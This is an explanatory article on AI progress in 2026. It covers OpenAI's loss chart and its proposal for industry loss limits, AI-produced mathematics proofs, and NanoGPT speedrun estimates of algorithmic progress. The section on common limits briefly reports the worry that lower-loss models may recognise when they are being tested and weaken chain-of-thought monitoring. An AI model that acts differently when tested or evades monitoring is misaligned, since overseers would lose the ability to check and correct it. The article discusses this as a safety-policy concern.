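Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5 in June 2026, along with Claude Fable 5, a version for general use with more safeguards. Both share one base model, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*. Anthropic says Mythos 5's training data ends in January 2026, a month after the reported cutoff for Mythos Preview, so Mythos 5 and Mythos Preview could also share a base model. Anthropic gives a cutoff of June 2026 for Mythos 5.1, so it must have trained that model on newer text. It could have done this in a new pretraining run or by continuing the old one.

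Size alone doesn't determine how Anthropic's models rank. *Claude Debuts Another Opus* reports that Claude Opus 5 is cheaper to run than Fable 5 and better at many tasks. If Opus 5 is also the smaller model, then newer data, better methods or more RL made up for its size.

Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, which Anthropic released on 9 November 2026, again share one underlying model. They cost about 20% less than version 5.1 and generate output up to 30% faster, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic unveils Claude Fable 5.2, Mythos 5.2 ahead of potential IPO*. In Anthropic's tests, Fable 5.2 scored 49.1% on FrontierCode 2.0, a coding benchmark, compared with 32.4% for Fable 5.1. On Terminal-Bench-Science, a set of scientific research tasks, the score rose from 52.6% to 74.6%. These gains are comparable to those of Mythos Preview over Opus 4.6. On its product page for Mythos 5.2, Anthropic doesn't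 mention pretraining or say whether the base model is new.

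## OpenAI's published loss figures and the 2026 results in mathematics

On 22 November 2026, OpenAI published a measurement of its base models on their own, which none of these launches had included. *Perplexity and Intelligence*, a post by the company's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, includes a chart of the loss of OpenAI's models since GPT-3.5. Pachocki argues that new abilities come mainly from lowering this loss, and he proposes that developers agree not to lower it past certain limits until they can monitor their models better.

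### The loss of each model

OpenAI measured the loss on a fixed snapshot of its internal code, which it had kept out of training, according to Hindustan Times:

| Model | Loss (log-perplexity) | Typical probability given to the right token |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | about 0.99 | 37% |
| GPT-4 | about 0.91 | 40% |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 42% |
| o3 | 0.902 | 41% |
| GPT-5.2 | about 0.885 | 41% |
| GPT-5.5 | close to GPT-4.5 | about 42% |
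| GPT-5.6 Sol | about 0.82 | 44% |
| GPT-6 | below 0.8 | at least 45% |
| GPT-6.2 | about 0.76 | 47% |
| Unreleased model | about 0.73 | 48% |

Pachocki gives the first two values in his text, and the last two come from the end of the chart. The values for GPT-4.5 and o3 come from a Chinese commentary, DoNews' *困惑度，为什么成了衡量RSI进度的“度量衡”？* (2026), which also puts the fall from GPT-4 to GPT-5.2 at 0.025. The other entries are less exact. The blogger thezvi's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) describes GPT-5.5 as similar to GPT-4.5. Microsoft has compared one of its models, at 0.819, with GPT-5.6 Sol. The Chinese journalist 苏's *OpenAI又想叫暂停* (2026) reports losses below 0.8 from GPT-6 onwards.

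The last column is *e* raised to the power of minus the loss, which gives the geometric average of the probabilities the model assigned to the right tokens. It doesn't mean that GPT-4 predicted the right token 40% of the time. If a model gives the right token a probability of 90% in one place and 18% in another, the geometric average is 40%, while the ordinary average is 54%. Code contains many tokens that are almost certain, such as closing brackets, and a few that are hard to predict, such as the name of a new function.

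The small improvement from 40% to 47% applies to every token, so it compounds over a passage. A loss lower by 0.15 makes an exact passage of 20 tokens, roughly a line or two of code, 20 times as probable (*e*^3), and one of 100 tokens about 3 million times as probable.

Most of the fall in loss is recent. By DoNews's figures, it was 0.025 over the 33 months from GPT-4 to GPT-5.2 and 0.110 between February and November 2026. Pachocki attributes the faster fall mostly to long-term research and investment in compute, and a smaller part to automation. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, takes the chart as proof that pretraining still works, but would like to see the same losses plotted against training compute. Without that plot, outsiders can't tell how much of the improvement came from larger runs and how much from better methods.

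Kourabi and Patel claim that OpenAI used GPT-4o's base model for o3 and the whole GPT-5 series. If o3 and GPT-5.2 had exactly the same base, their published losses should match, but GPT-5.2's is about 0.017 lower. OpenAI must have either replaced the base or trained it further. Further training would fit the rest of Kourabi and Patel's account, in which data from post-training projects goes back into mid-training.

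### Why loss might measure intelligence

Pachocki calls a base model a compressor. Any model that predicts text can also compress it, because a token it gave probability *p* takes about −log₂ *p* bits to store. At GPT-4's loss, a million tokens of OpenAI's code would take about 164 kilobytes, and at GPT-6.2's loss about 137. Shrinking the file further requires finding more regularities in the code, such as what a function is for or how two files depend on each other. On this view, post-training and prompting mostly bring out intelligence that compression has already created.

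As evidence, Pachocki lists what became possible as prediction improved. GPT-2 could write coherent paragraphs, and GPT-3 could learn a task from a few examples. GPT-3.5, at a loss of about 0.99, could hold a fluent conversation. GPT-4, at about 0.91, could make good use of written-out reasoning, which led OpenAI to train models specifically to reason. What he calls transformative capabilities in cybersecurity and mathematics appeared below 0.8.

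Everyone named these thresholds after the abilities had appeared. thezvi reports that Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longstanding critic of AI development, replied that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which loss. Pachocki agrees that this wasn't clear in advance, and regards it as a reason to take the loss seriously, since the next abilities will also come as a surprise. But a list drawn up afterwards can't show whether lower loss caused the abilities or only coincided with them. Loss fell over the same years that data, reinforcement learning (RL) and tools improved and spending rose, so almost any late ability would have come when loss was low. thezvi makes this point about mathematics, accepting Pachocki's account of what happened but not that the lower loss caused it.

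Pachocki expects further transformative capabilities at a loss of about 0.68 to 0.70, where the typical probability of the right token would reach 50%, but he says he doesn't know what they will be. This makes his prediction hard to test, because OpenAI's models will almost certainly be able to do something new by the time they reach that loss. A proper test would require naming a task and a loss beforehand, as OpenAI did when it forecast GPT-4's coding scores. Du and colleagues did find thresholds of this type in experiments, but they trained all their models on the same data, and OpenAI surely didn't do that with its models from 2022 to 2026.

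Average loss is also probably only loosely connected to the most valuable abilities. DoNews repeats an example from Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's former chief scientist, that a reader who can name the murderer on the last page of a detective story must have understood the book. This is a good argument that prediction can require understanding. But the murderer's name might be one token in 100,000, so a model that raised its probability for that token from 10% to 90% would lower its average loss on the book by only 0.00002. A large gain in understanding can therefore leave the average almost unchanged, and a noticeable drop in the average may come from thousands of easier tokens.

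### Open problems in mathematics

Mathematics is Pachocki's main example of a sudden change. OpenAI had tested its models on unsolved problems for more than a year. He says groundbreaking results began when the company switched to a model with a loss of about 0.76. Researchers saw answers to questions they had thought about for years arrive one after another in a single Slack thread. Su adds that OpenAI hadn't trained the model specifically for any of the problems.

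On 6 October 2026, OpenAI posted 722 mathematical manuscripts written by an internal model to GitHub. Many came with proofs in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step of an argument. OpenAI warned that the results without such proofs could contain errors.

DoNews reports that one manuscript proves a weakened form of the Riemann hypothesis. The hypothesis concerns the zeros of the zeta function, which determine how irregularly the prime numbers are distributed. Mathematicians have long known that the zeros that matter have a real part between 0 and 1, and the hypothesis is that it is always exactly 1/2. Earlier proofs couldn't exclude zeros with real parts arbitrarily close to 1. The manuscript's proof, if correct, excludes any with a real part above 7/8.

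The result would limit the error in the standard estimate of the number of primes below *x*. Ignoring logarithmic factors, the error would be at most about *x*^(7/8), compared with *x*^(1/2) if the full hypothesis is true. For *x* = 10^40, there are about 10^38 primes, and the two limits are 10^35 and 10^20. Jared Duker Lichtman, a mathematician at Stanford, called the result the most important achievement in AI mathematics so far.

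Six weeks later, on 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, claimed that he had used Claude to find proofs of the Riemann hypothesis itself and its generalised form. He published a four-page note and about 17 million lines of Lean code. Claude's draft in ordinary mathematical language ran to more than 250,000 pages, which he considered too long to publish. The next day, the communities that maintain Lean and its mathematical library confirmed that the code compiles.

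That is strong evidence, but not conclusive. When Lean code compiles, the computer has checked each step from the stated assumptions to the stated conclusion. People still have to check that the formal conclusion is the Riemann hypothesis and that the code hasn't introduced extra assumptions. They also have to work out the argument from code that Alpöge accepts is full of redundant material. In late November, the Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers a prize for a proof, still listed the problem as unsolved. Terence Tao, a leading mathematician, had suggested in October that real progress might take until about 2050. After the announcement, he wrote that the proof seemed to draw on all the modern advances in two large fields and would take time to digest, but he didn't endorse it.

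If the proof is correct, it implies OpenAI's weaker result. It would also offer an obvious way to test Pachocki's claim, by checking whether Claude reached this level at a similar loss. Nobody outside Anthropic can check this, because the company hasn't published its losses.

### How much came from reinforcement learning and repeated attempts

A new model usually has new post-training as well as a lower loss, so it is hard to tell how much each contributed to the gains on FrontierMath Tier 4, a benchmark of research-level problems. GPT-5.5 scored 35.4% in April 2026, eight points more than GPT-5.4. In September, GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on a corrected set of 43 problems, and Epoch AI, which runs the benchmark, declared it saturated. The September score isn't strictly comparable with the earlier ones, but the corrections are unlikely to account for a rise of that size.

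The timing fits Pachocki's account, because the loss fell from nearly 0.88 to below 0.8 between those two models. But the modest gain in April came with a new base model too. OpenAI could also have changed its RL, the length of the models' reasoning and the tools around them between April and September.

Whether a model solves an open problem also depends on how many times it tries. Suppose an older model has a 0.01% chance of proving a theorem on each attempt, and a newer one has a 1% chance. With 100 attempts, the older model finds a proof about 1% of the time and the newer one 63% of the time. With 300 attempts, the newer one succeeds 95% of the time. A steady improvement in the chance per attempt could look like a sudden breakthrough, just as all-or-nothing scoring can make other abilities seem to emerge suddenly.

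In mathematics, Lean can check which attempt at a proof worked, but most other research has no equivalent check. This is one reason to be cautious about Pachocki's suggestion that AI could produce a similar surge of advances in pretraining, possibly as soon as 2027.

The 722 manuscripts are only the successes, and the results would be easier to interpret alongside the total number of problems and attempts. A more direct test of pretraining's contribution would give base models with losses of about 0.82 and 0.76 the same post-training and the same number of attempts at the same problems. If the older, higher-loss model solved nearly as many, the gains would be mostly due to RL and inference compute. OpenAI has both base models and could run this test. The chess experiments by Shen and colleagues suggest that the lower-loss model would do better and that the difference would grow with more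 RL, but the models in those experiments were very small.

### Similar loss, very different abilities

The chart provides the best evidence that loss is an incomplete measure of ability. Loss fell by less than 3% between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, while OpenAI's models went from chatbots to systems that could carry out long tasks with tools. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.2* describes the model as better than any before it at complex, real-world tasks. As thezvi concludes, nearly all of OpenAI's progress from 2023 to late 2025, apart from the larger GPT-4.5, must have come from post-training and the move to reasoning models.

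OpenAI's o3 has a higher (worse) loss than GPT-4.5, which came out two months earlier, but DoNews notes that o3 did better on many benchmarks.

GPT-5.5 came out 14 months after GPT-4.5 and has a similar loss. Yet it did about as well on FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of problems for research mathematicians, as GPT-4.5 had done on AIME, a contest for gifted teenagers. Much of the difference is probably due to GPT-5.5's ability to reason at length before answering, which GPT-4.5 lacked.

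Pachocki concedes that chain-of-thought reasoning greatly increases what a model can do without affecting the loss. But he argues that the loss measures the abilities a base model makes possible, which OpenAI may take years to bring out. On this account, GPT-4 already had most of what a reasoning model needs, and o3 and GPT-5.2 were the delayed result.

This defence is reasonable, and it can be tested. If GPT-4.5's base model is as good as GPT-5.5's, GPT-4.5 should reach about the same level after GPT-5.5's post-training. A large remaining gap would mean that something other than the loss on internal code had improved in the base model, such as its knowledge of mathematics or its handling of long inputs. Without tests like this, the defence risks explaining any result, because supporters can attribute a new ability to pretraining if loss fell and to late elicitation if it didn't.

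In Raschka's more modest version of the division, pretraining supplies knowledge, post-training lets the model use it, and the surrounding software lets the model apply it to a task. He finds it striking that loss still tracks perceived performance so well. His view is consistent with everything on the chart, since it doesn't require loss alone to determine what a finished model can do.

### Whether the curve is accurate

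OpenAI switched from the cl100k tokenizer, used by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, to o200k with GPT-4o. thezvi passes on a concern that the chart doesn't correct for this change. If it doesn't, the chart probably understates the early progress, because o200k has about twice as many entries and so tends to cut the same text into fewer, longer tokens, each of which is harder to predict.

Suppose o200k splits the test code into 3% fewer tokens. GPT-4's loss of 0.91 would become 0.94 in the new tokens, and the improvement from GPT-4 to GPT-5.2 would be about 0.05, twice as large as it appears. This could restore only a little of the connection between loss and ability in those years, because the loss also barely changed between o3 and GPT-5.2, which both came after the switch. The steep fall in 2026 isn't affected unless OpenAI changed tokenizers again.

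According to thezvi, OpenAI admits that it held out only a small amount of data for testing. If the losses on individual tokens had a standard deviation of 2 and the test contained 100,000 independent tokens, the average would have a standard error of about 0.006. That is a quarter of the fall from GPT-4 to GPT-5.2 but only 4% of the 0.15 fall from GPT-4 to GPT-6.2. Real code is repetitive, so its tokens aren't independent and the error would be larger. But OpenAI tests every model on the same text, so much of the error cancels out when it compares two of them. Small differences, such as the one between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5.5, deserve little weight, but chance is unlikely to explain a fall of 0.15.

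The greater problem is that the test uses only one company's code. Pachocki chose this test because OpenAI currently relies on it most, and he warns that it is a poor guide to GPT-2 and GPT-3 because of what those models were trained on. The same concern applies to newer models, though less strongly. If a laboratory doubles the share of code in its training text, the model's loss on code will probably improve more than the model does in general. Such a change could explain some of the steep fall in 2026. The results in mathematics and cybersecurity make it likely that something else improved too, but losses on several kinds of text would be more convincing.

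Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford who studies trends in AI, is concerned that the long flat stretch and sudden fall in OpenAI's loss curve are an artefact of measurement. thezvi doubts this but considers it possible. Evidence from outside OpenAI supports at least the general shape of the curve. Epoch AI had already estimated that GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5, and Kan and colleagues had reported that OpenAI didn't increase the scale of pretraining again until the model behind GPT-5.5. Both findings suggest that loss would improve little in 2025 and more in 2026, though neither shows how steep the fall was.

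**The unknown floor.** Pachocki says that OpenAI doesn't know how much of the loss on its code is unavoidable, and that near this floor, smaller falls will correspond to larger leaps in intelligence. The following example uses two invented floors:

| Floor | Share of the avoidable loss removed from GPT-4 to GPT-6.2 | Share of the rest removed by going from 0.76 to 0.70 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 25% | 13% |
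| 0.60 | 48% | 38% |

If the floor is 0.60, GPT-4 had 0.31 of avoidable loss and GPT-6.2 has 0.16, so a further drop of 0.06 would remove more than a third of what remains. If the floor is 0.30, the same drop would remove a much smaller share. The size of a fall on the chart therefore does not directly measure how much a model has improved. It is also an assumption that small falls near the floor bring large leaps in ability. Removing the last of the avoidable loss might require deep reasoning about programs, or it might only require learning how OpenAI's engineers tend to name things.

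### Lower loss doesn't always mean fewer mistakes

PYMNTS reports a more basic criticism from Google DeepMind researchers, that a low score doesn't prove a model is accurate. Loss rewards confidence as well as correctness, so a more confident model can have a lower loss and still make more mistakes.

Suppose two models write the same ten-token program, each choosing its most likely token at every step. The first gives the right token a probability of 60% every time, so it writes the program correctly, with a loss of 0.51. The second gives the right token 95% in nine places but 10% in the other, where a wrong token is more likely. Its program doesn't work, although its loss is only 0.28.

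Confidence and accuracy usually improve together between models as different as GPT-4 and GPT-6.2. The criticism matters more when the losses are close, and for any rule that would treat losses of 0.69 and 0.71 differently.

### Microsoft's comparable figure

The day after Pachocki's post, Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft AI, published a loss of 0.819 for Microsoft's MAI-2 Base on the same code. He described this as in the same range as the loss of GPT-5.6 Sol's base model. Microsoft used OpenAI's test set with permission, and its model has the same tokenizer as OpenAI's, so Suleyman considers the two numbers directly comparable, and thezvi agrees.

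Other companies can't easily do the same. Suleyman called Microsoft's access to the test set a special case, and said that labs with different tokenizers might have to report bits per byte and use other test data. A shared test also becomes less useful as more companies get copies, because its code could end up in someone's training data.

Even the Microsoft comparison may not be entirely fair. A company's code has its own libraries, names and conventions, so if OpenAI trained its models on other parts of the same codebase, those models would have an advantage on the held-out part unrelated to general ability. In that case, 0.819 would understate MAI-2's ability. The figure is still the first direct comparison of base models from two large companies on unpublished text. It places Microsoft's base model well behind GPT-6.2's, but doesn't show how the finished models compare.

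### The proposal for common limits

Pachocki published in order to persuade other developers to accept limits. He expects that models at a loss of 0.68 to 0.70 will be better at recognising when they are being tested, and that the main methods for checking their behaviour will work less well. He asks developers to agree on how to evaluate such a model, and how to challenge the evidence that it is safe, before anyone uses it.

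Pachocki also wants an industry standard that sets a first limit, based on perplexity and other measurements, and a concrete achievement that would allow developers to exceed it. His example is a successor to chain-of-thought monitoring, in which people or programs read the reasoning a model writes out and look for signs of bad intentions. He was one of 41 researchers who described that method in 2025 as promising but fragile, DoNews reports. After the first limit, developers would set further ones in the same way. He hasn't said what the first limit should be or when it should start, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI chief scientist urges industry limits on AI development*.

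Boaz Barak, a researcher at OpenAI, described the underlying worry as a loop in which clever ideas lower the loss, and models with a lower loss are better at producing clever ideas. He doesn't think companies should race to repeat this loop until they have models they can't monitor or control.

A limit on loss has advantages over limits based on training compute or benchmarks. Compute limits become weaker as methods improve, because a laboratory can make a better model with the same compute. A METR employee who posts as Tenobrus, speaking for himself, preferred perplexity to compute for this reason, though he was unsure that perplexity was exactly the right measure. Benchmarks become less useful as models improve. Those in use at the time of GPT-3 were mostly saturated by GPT-4, and FrontierMath Tier 4 lasted little more than a year. A laboratory can also measure loss during pretraining,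 before it has invested in making the model useful.

But a limit on loss wouldn't limit the growth of RL. OpenAI's models improved enormously from GPT-4 to GPT-5.2 while the loss fell by only 0.025, and a company held to a loss of 0.76 could continue to improve its models in the same way. This is presumably why Pachocki says "perplexity and other measurements", but he doesn't specify the others.

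Developers could also meet such a limit without giving up much. A tokenizer that splits the test code into 20% more tokens would change a loss of 0.76 to 0.63, even if the model predicted the code no better. Measuring in bits per byte would remove this problem, but a company could still use less code in pretraining, which would keep its loss on the test high, and add the code later. An agreement would therefore need rules on the test text and on when in training companies measure the loss, and probably outside inspectors.

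### How other developers responded

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called the post the most important thing the company had published in a while and endorsed common limits. He linked them to the White House accord of September 2026, in which the largest American developers agreed to set safety standards.

Microsoft went furthest among the other companies. Suleyman supported OpenAI's "transparency initiative" and committed Microsoft to sharing its pretraining progress on a common test set, but not to keeping its figure above any set level. The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI's Pachocki Proposes Perplexity as AI Safety Metric* (2026) found no sign in the post or in early coverage that any other developer had agreed to the proposal.

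By 30 November, Anthropic hadn't published comparable figures, according to thezvi, who called on it and Google to do so. Anthropic has said that it prefers tests of capability, but hasn't proposed a specific measure. The reason it hasn't published may be legal, thezvi suggests, because Anthropic had recently sold shares to the public and was in a quiet period until 14 December. Publishing a new technical figure during that period could expose it to claims that it should have told investors earlier. Or Anthropic may simply not want rivals to know its models' losses.

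Ajeya Cotra of METR called perplexity a natural measure for many schemes to slow development and hoped that other companies would publish their own perplexity figures. Some reactions in China were more suspicious. 苏 reports accusations that OpenAI wanted common limits to gain time. 苏 also reports complaints that the company still discloses too little and should rename itself ClosedAI. DoNews sees the post as OpenAI's attempt to regain control of the debate.

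A commercial motive is plausible, since a common limit would suit whichever company is closest to it, and OpenAI already has an unreleased model at 0.73. But the motive doesn't affect whether the figures are right, and OpenAI gave its competitors useful information by releasing them. A harder problem is getting every leading developer to join, including those that release their models openly and those outside the United States, because the limits won't work otherwise. Donald Trump has opposed broad restrictions on AI development, so for now the limits would probably have to be voluntary.

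## The NanoGPT speedrun and how fast training becomes cheaper

OpenAI's loss chart doesn't separate the effect of better methods from that of larger training runs. The NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model in the least time, comes much closer. All entrants use the same chips and text and have to reach the same loss, so a faster time can only come from a better method or better code. They also publish the code for each record.

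### The rules and the record

The model is about the size of the smallest GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019 with 124 million parameters. Entrants train it on one machine with eight H100 GPUs until it reaches a loss of 3.28 on held-out text from FineWeb, a public collection of web pages. At that loss, the model typically assigns the right token a probability of about 4%. The loss isn't comparable with those on OpenAI's chart, which were measured on code.

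Jordan (2024), who founded the contest, sets out its rules in *Modded-NanoGPT*. Entrants can't change the stream of training or test tokens. Because the loss varies from run to run, they have to submit enough runs to show that the average is 3.28 or lower, with less than a 1% chance of a fluke. A later rule bans certain compiler settings that save a few seconds of training but can add half an hour of preparation. Entrants may change almost anything else.

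The ban on changing the tokens matters because a different tokenizer can shorten training without helping the model learn more from the same text. In January 2025, when the record was about 3 minutes, one entrant reached 2.77 minutes with a tokenizer that had about half as many entries. His model was faster because it had fewer possible tokens to score at each position, which took less arithmetic. Jordan described the result as interesting but didn't count it as a record.

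The contest began in May 2024 with a program by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy that took 45 minutes. In an April analysis, METR (2026), a research organisation that tests what AI systems can do, counted 77 records by 36 contributors. The last of these took 86 seconds, 31 times faster than Karpathy's program. In June, Recursive's *First Steps Toward Automated AI Research* (2026) reported that the company's automated research system had achieved a time of 77.5 seconds.

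### Where the savings came from

Five of the early records show how varied the improvements were:

| Change | Date | Minutes before | Minutes after | Time saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Better learning rate, rotary embeddings | June 2024 | 45 | 31.4 | 30% |
| Muon optimiser | October 2024 | 31.4 | 24.9 | 21% |
| Four changes to the architecture | October 2024 | 22.3 | 15.2 | 32% |
| FlexAttention | November 2024 | 7.2 | 5.03 | 30% |
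| Lower cap on output scores | January 2025 | 3.57 | 3.4 | 5% |

Rotary embeddings encode each token's position by rotating its query and key, so that how well two tokens match depends on the distance between them. Muon is the optimiser DeepSeek later used for V4. The four architectural changes included rescaling queries and keys to a standard size, which DeepSeek also did in V4, and starting some matrices at zero.

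FlexAttention is a tool in PyTorch, the software most researchers use to build models. It let the entrant replace sequences of 1,024 tokens with sequences of 64,000 while skipping many of the comparisons between tokens. METR notes that the tool is sophisticated but was fairly simple to adopt. The last change in the table was even simpler. The program already capped the score the model could give any possible next token, and the entrant lowered the cap from 30 to 15.

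Most of the speedup came from learning more from each token. By February 2025, the contest's best program needed 3 minutes and 0.73 billion tokens, compared with 45 minutes and 10 billion tokens for Karpathy's starting program. It took 15 times less time but used 13.7 times fewer tokens, so it processed tokens only about 10% faster. *Measuring the dark energy of AI progress*, an essay on the contest, reaches the same conclusion for the period to 2026. It uses AI models' estimates of the arithmetic in each record, and attributes a factor of only about 1.1 to faster execution of the same arithmetic. Karpathy's program already used the chips well, which left little to gain from faster execution.

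As the easy gains ran out, entrants worked on smaller and smaller details. *How the NanoGPT Speedrun WR dropped by 20% in 3 months* lists 16 changes from 2025, with a rough estimate of the time each saved. The largest saved about 4 seconds and the smallest half a second. Changes to the model or training method account for 19 seconds of the savings, and engineering changes, such as fetching the next batch of data in the background, account for 9.

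Little of the speedup came from new ideas. METR, with help from an AI model, sorted the records by where their main idea came from. Ideas taken directly from papers and software libraries made training 6.7 times faster, adapted ideas 3.0 times, and ideas invented in the contest 1.6 times; these factors multiply. The first 20 records mostly brought an old design up to date, and Muon was the only invention among them. A third of the later records were inventions, but by then each record saved much less time.

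### What carries over to large models

Muon is the clearest example of an idea from the contest being used in large models. DeepSeek-V4 and Kimi K2 were trained with it, and so was GLM-4.5, another large Chinese model, according to METR. But such optimisers lose much of their advantage as models grow, so the 21% saving in the contest isn't a good estimate of what a frontier laboratory saves by using Muon.

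To test whether the whole recipe works on a larger model, Jordan took the contest's program from 18 October 2024 and enlarged the model to 1.5 billion parameters, the size of the largest GPT-2. Matching that GPT-2's score on HellaSwag cost $233, while Karpathy's program cost $576, about 2.5 times as much. On the small model, the records of that date were 3.4 to 3.8 times faster than Karpathy's program. The two tests measure different things, but the comparison suggests that much of the gain, but not all, carried over to a model twelve times larger.

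Jordan doesn't expect every method to work on larger models. He singles out methods that impose extra structure on the network, such as the cap on output scores. Larger models presumably need these less. Other tricks, such as a carefully tuned learning rate, may work only at one model size. Entrants have also tested thousands of variations against the same text and target, so some records may depend on peculiarities of that text.

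The contest also leaves out much of what a pretraining team works on. DeepSeek-V4-Pro has about 13,000 times as many parameters as the contest's model. Entrants never have to split a model across thousands of chips, balance the load across hundreds of experts or recover from a loss spike days into a run, and they can't improve the training text.

### Turning a saving into a yearly rate

Researchers usually express algorithmic progress as the factor by which the compute needed for a given performance falls each year:

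yearly factor = (old compute / new compute)^(1 / number of years)

Willison (2026) quotes an example from Karpathy that measures cost instead of compute. OpenAI trained the largest GPT-2 in 2019 on 32 of Google's TPU v3 devices for 168 hours, which cost about $43,000 at $8 per device-hour. In January 2026, Karpathy could train a model with a slightly higher average score than GPT-2 on 22 tests in about three hours, for $73. The cost had fallen 589-fold in seven years, or by a factor of about 2.5 a year.

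Part of that saving came from cheaper computing. *Measuring the dark energy of AI progress* estimates that by 2024 a dollar bought about 11 times as much arithmetic as in 2019. Dividing 589 by 11 leaves a factor of 54 for better methods, or 1.8 per year. The estimate of 11 assumes an H100 peak speed about twice the 16-bit peak implied by Meta's figures for Llama 3. With the lower speed, chips account for a factor of about 5.4, and the factor for methods rises to almost 2 per year.

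The choice of dates can affect the estimated rate even more. The speedrun's 31-fold gain took 22 months, or a factor of 6.5 a year. But the starting program reproduced a 2019 design, and the early records mostly added improvements that researchers had made since then. *Measuring the dark energy of AI progress* therefore spreads the gain over the seven years from 2019 to 2026, which gives a factor of about 1.6 a year. Starting instead in February 2025, when the record was 3.0 minutes, leaves out the catching up. From then, the record fell by a factor of 2.1 in 13 months, or about 2 a year. The two lower rates better reflect how fast researchers find new methods, because the 6.5 rate counts years of other people's earlier work as 22 months of progress.

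### Why estimates for the whole field disagree

The best-known estimate for the whole field, from *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho and colleagues, 2024), is that the compute needed for a given performance falls by a factor of 2.8 a year, usually rounded to 3. A December 2025 study by Ho and colleagues put the factor at about 6, with a very wide range. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which studies the risks of advanced AI, estimated a factor of 16 to 60 for catching up, where a later developer matches what a leading model could already do.

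Over ten years, these differences become very large. A yearly factor of 1.6 compounds to about 110, a factor of 2.8 to about 30,000, and a factor of 6 to about 60 million.

Scale explains part of the disagreement. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), Gundlach and colleagues measured the effect of individual innovations by experiment. Most helped small and large models about equally, but the largest gains came from a few that help more as compute increases, such as the transformer and Chinchilla's balance of model size and amount of training text.

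Suppose that an old and a new training method do equally well in a tiny run, but as compute grows, the avoidable loss falls as compute to the power −0.05 with the old method and −0.06 with the new one. When the old method uses a million times the compute of the tiny run, the new one can match it with a tenth as much. At a trillion times, the new one needs only a hundredth as much. The efficiency gain depends on the scale at which it is measured, so an estimate based on the largest models will be higher than one based on small models. Some of the progress attributed to algorithms in the higher estimate would not have been visible if laboratories hadn't also bought more chips.

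For models trained with about 10^18 operations, Gundlach and colleagues' results imply a 155-fold gain from 2012 to 2023, or 1.58-fold a year. *Measuring the dark energy of AI progress*, an essay by one of the study's co-authors, notes that this is close to the speedrun's 1.6. The two methods agree less closely for 2019 to 2023, the years that both cover, when the speedrun rate implies a 6.8-fold gain and the experiments only a 2.9-fold gain. The essay suggests that some speedrun tricks don't carry over to other models, that entrants have over-optimised for the test, and that the study probably missed some innovations.

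Estimates also differ in whether they count better training data. The speedrun excludes it, and Gundlach and colleagues' study mostly excludes it too. Karpathy matched the smallest GPT-2's HellaSwag score with about a tenth of the text that OpenAI probably used. Counting this reduction raises the total gain from about 30-fold to about 300-fold, and the yearly gain from 1.6-fold to 2.2-fold, which is closer to Ho and colleagues' 2.8-fold. But much of the reduction comes from using data better, since OpenAI probably trained GPT-2 on the same text about ten times. The newer text, selected educational web pages, may also suit HellaSwag particularly well.

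A third difference is whether equal performance means equal loss or equal benchmark scores, which post-training alone can raise. A developer who is catching up can also copy published methods and train on text from stronger models. This probably explains much of the gap between MIRI's estimate and the others. A leading laboratory has no stronger model to learn from, so 16 to 60 is probably too high for it. The speedrun rate is probably too low, because it leaves out better data and the methods that help most at large scale.

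### AI systems that speed up given code

AI systems now do some of this work. They can make training cheaper by making a given program run faster or by finding a method that learns more from the same computation. Chip speed limits the first kind of gain. Meta's chips ran at 41% of their theoretical maximum speed when training Llama 3, so perfect code would have made that run only about 2.4 times faster, unless Meta had also changed the number format or the calculation. No comparable limit is known for gains from better learning methods.

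Anthropic's best-known test is of the first type. The company gives each new model some code that trains a small AI model and asks it to make the code run as fast as possible while passing the same correctness checks. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times faster on average in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times faster in April 2026. A skilled person would need four to eight hours to make it 4 times faster. Anthropic calls Claude superhuman at this kind of task.

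The rise from 3 to 52 shows a large improvement in Claude, but it doesn't mean that Claude could make Anthropic's own training 52 times cheaper. A speedup that large is possible only if the starting code is very inefficient, and engineers at a frontier laboratory have already heavily optimised theirs. The test also runs on CPUs rather than GPUs, according to Prime Intellect, an AI company that has run similar tests. The human figure is how long a person takes to reach a 4-times speedup, not the largest speedup a person could achieve.

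Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve gives a better idea of what such work is worth in a real training run. It uses language models to propose changes to a program and automatic tests to select which ones to keep. Google DeepMind reported in 2025 that AlphaEvolve had sped up an important matrix-multiplication routine by 23%, which cut Gemini's training time by 1%. These figures imply that the routine took up about 5% of the run. A 1% saving is valuable on a run that costs hundreds of millions of dollars, but it is much smaller than the yearly gains from better methods.

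AI systems have done similar work in the speedrun. METR found that four of the 77 records credited an AI system along with a person. One system combined several steps of the loss calculation into one, and another improved how a routine used the chip's memory. A third, called Station, found that the compiled program had been ignoring one of its settings, a mistake people had missed for months. METR judged none of the four ideas to be deep, but they weren't clearly shallower than human contributions at the time. Nobody published how many failed attempts came before these successes or how closely people had guided the systems.

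### AI systems that look for better ways to learn

Early reasoning models could not reliably repeat improvements that people had already made. *The Automated LLM Speedrunning Benchmark* (2025) turned the contest's history into 19 tasks. In each, an AI agent received the program behind one record and had to match the speed of the next record, with or without hints. Agents using DeepSeek's R1 or OpenAI's o3-mini fell short of the human solutions even when the hints described the exact changes to the code.

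Those models are now old, but a newer test found similar weaknesses. *NanoGPT-Bench*, by the AI company Intology, tested coding agents on a stretch of the contest's history. The agents achieved only 9.3% of the progress people had made, and spent most of their compute on tuning settings. Some considered changes to the algorithm but tended to avoid implementing them.

A separate version of the speedrun tests learning methods more directly. It counts training steps instead of time, so faster code doesn't help. Entrants can change only the optimiser, the learning rate schedule, the starting values of the parameters and a few other settings. Bakouch (2026), in *the era of (auto) research*, says this version is more like research, because entrants look for the best method regardless of how long it takes to run.

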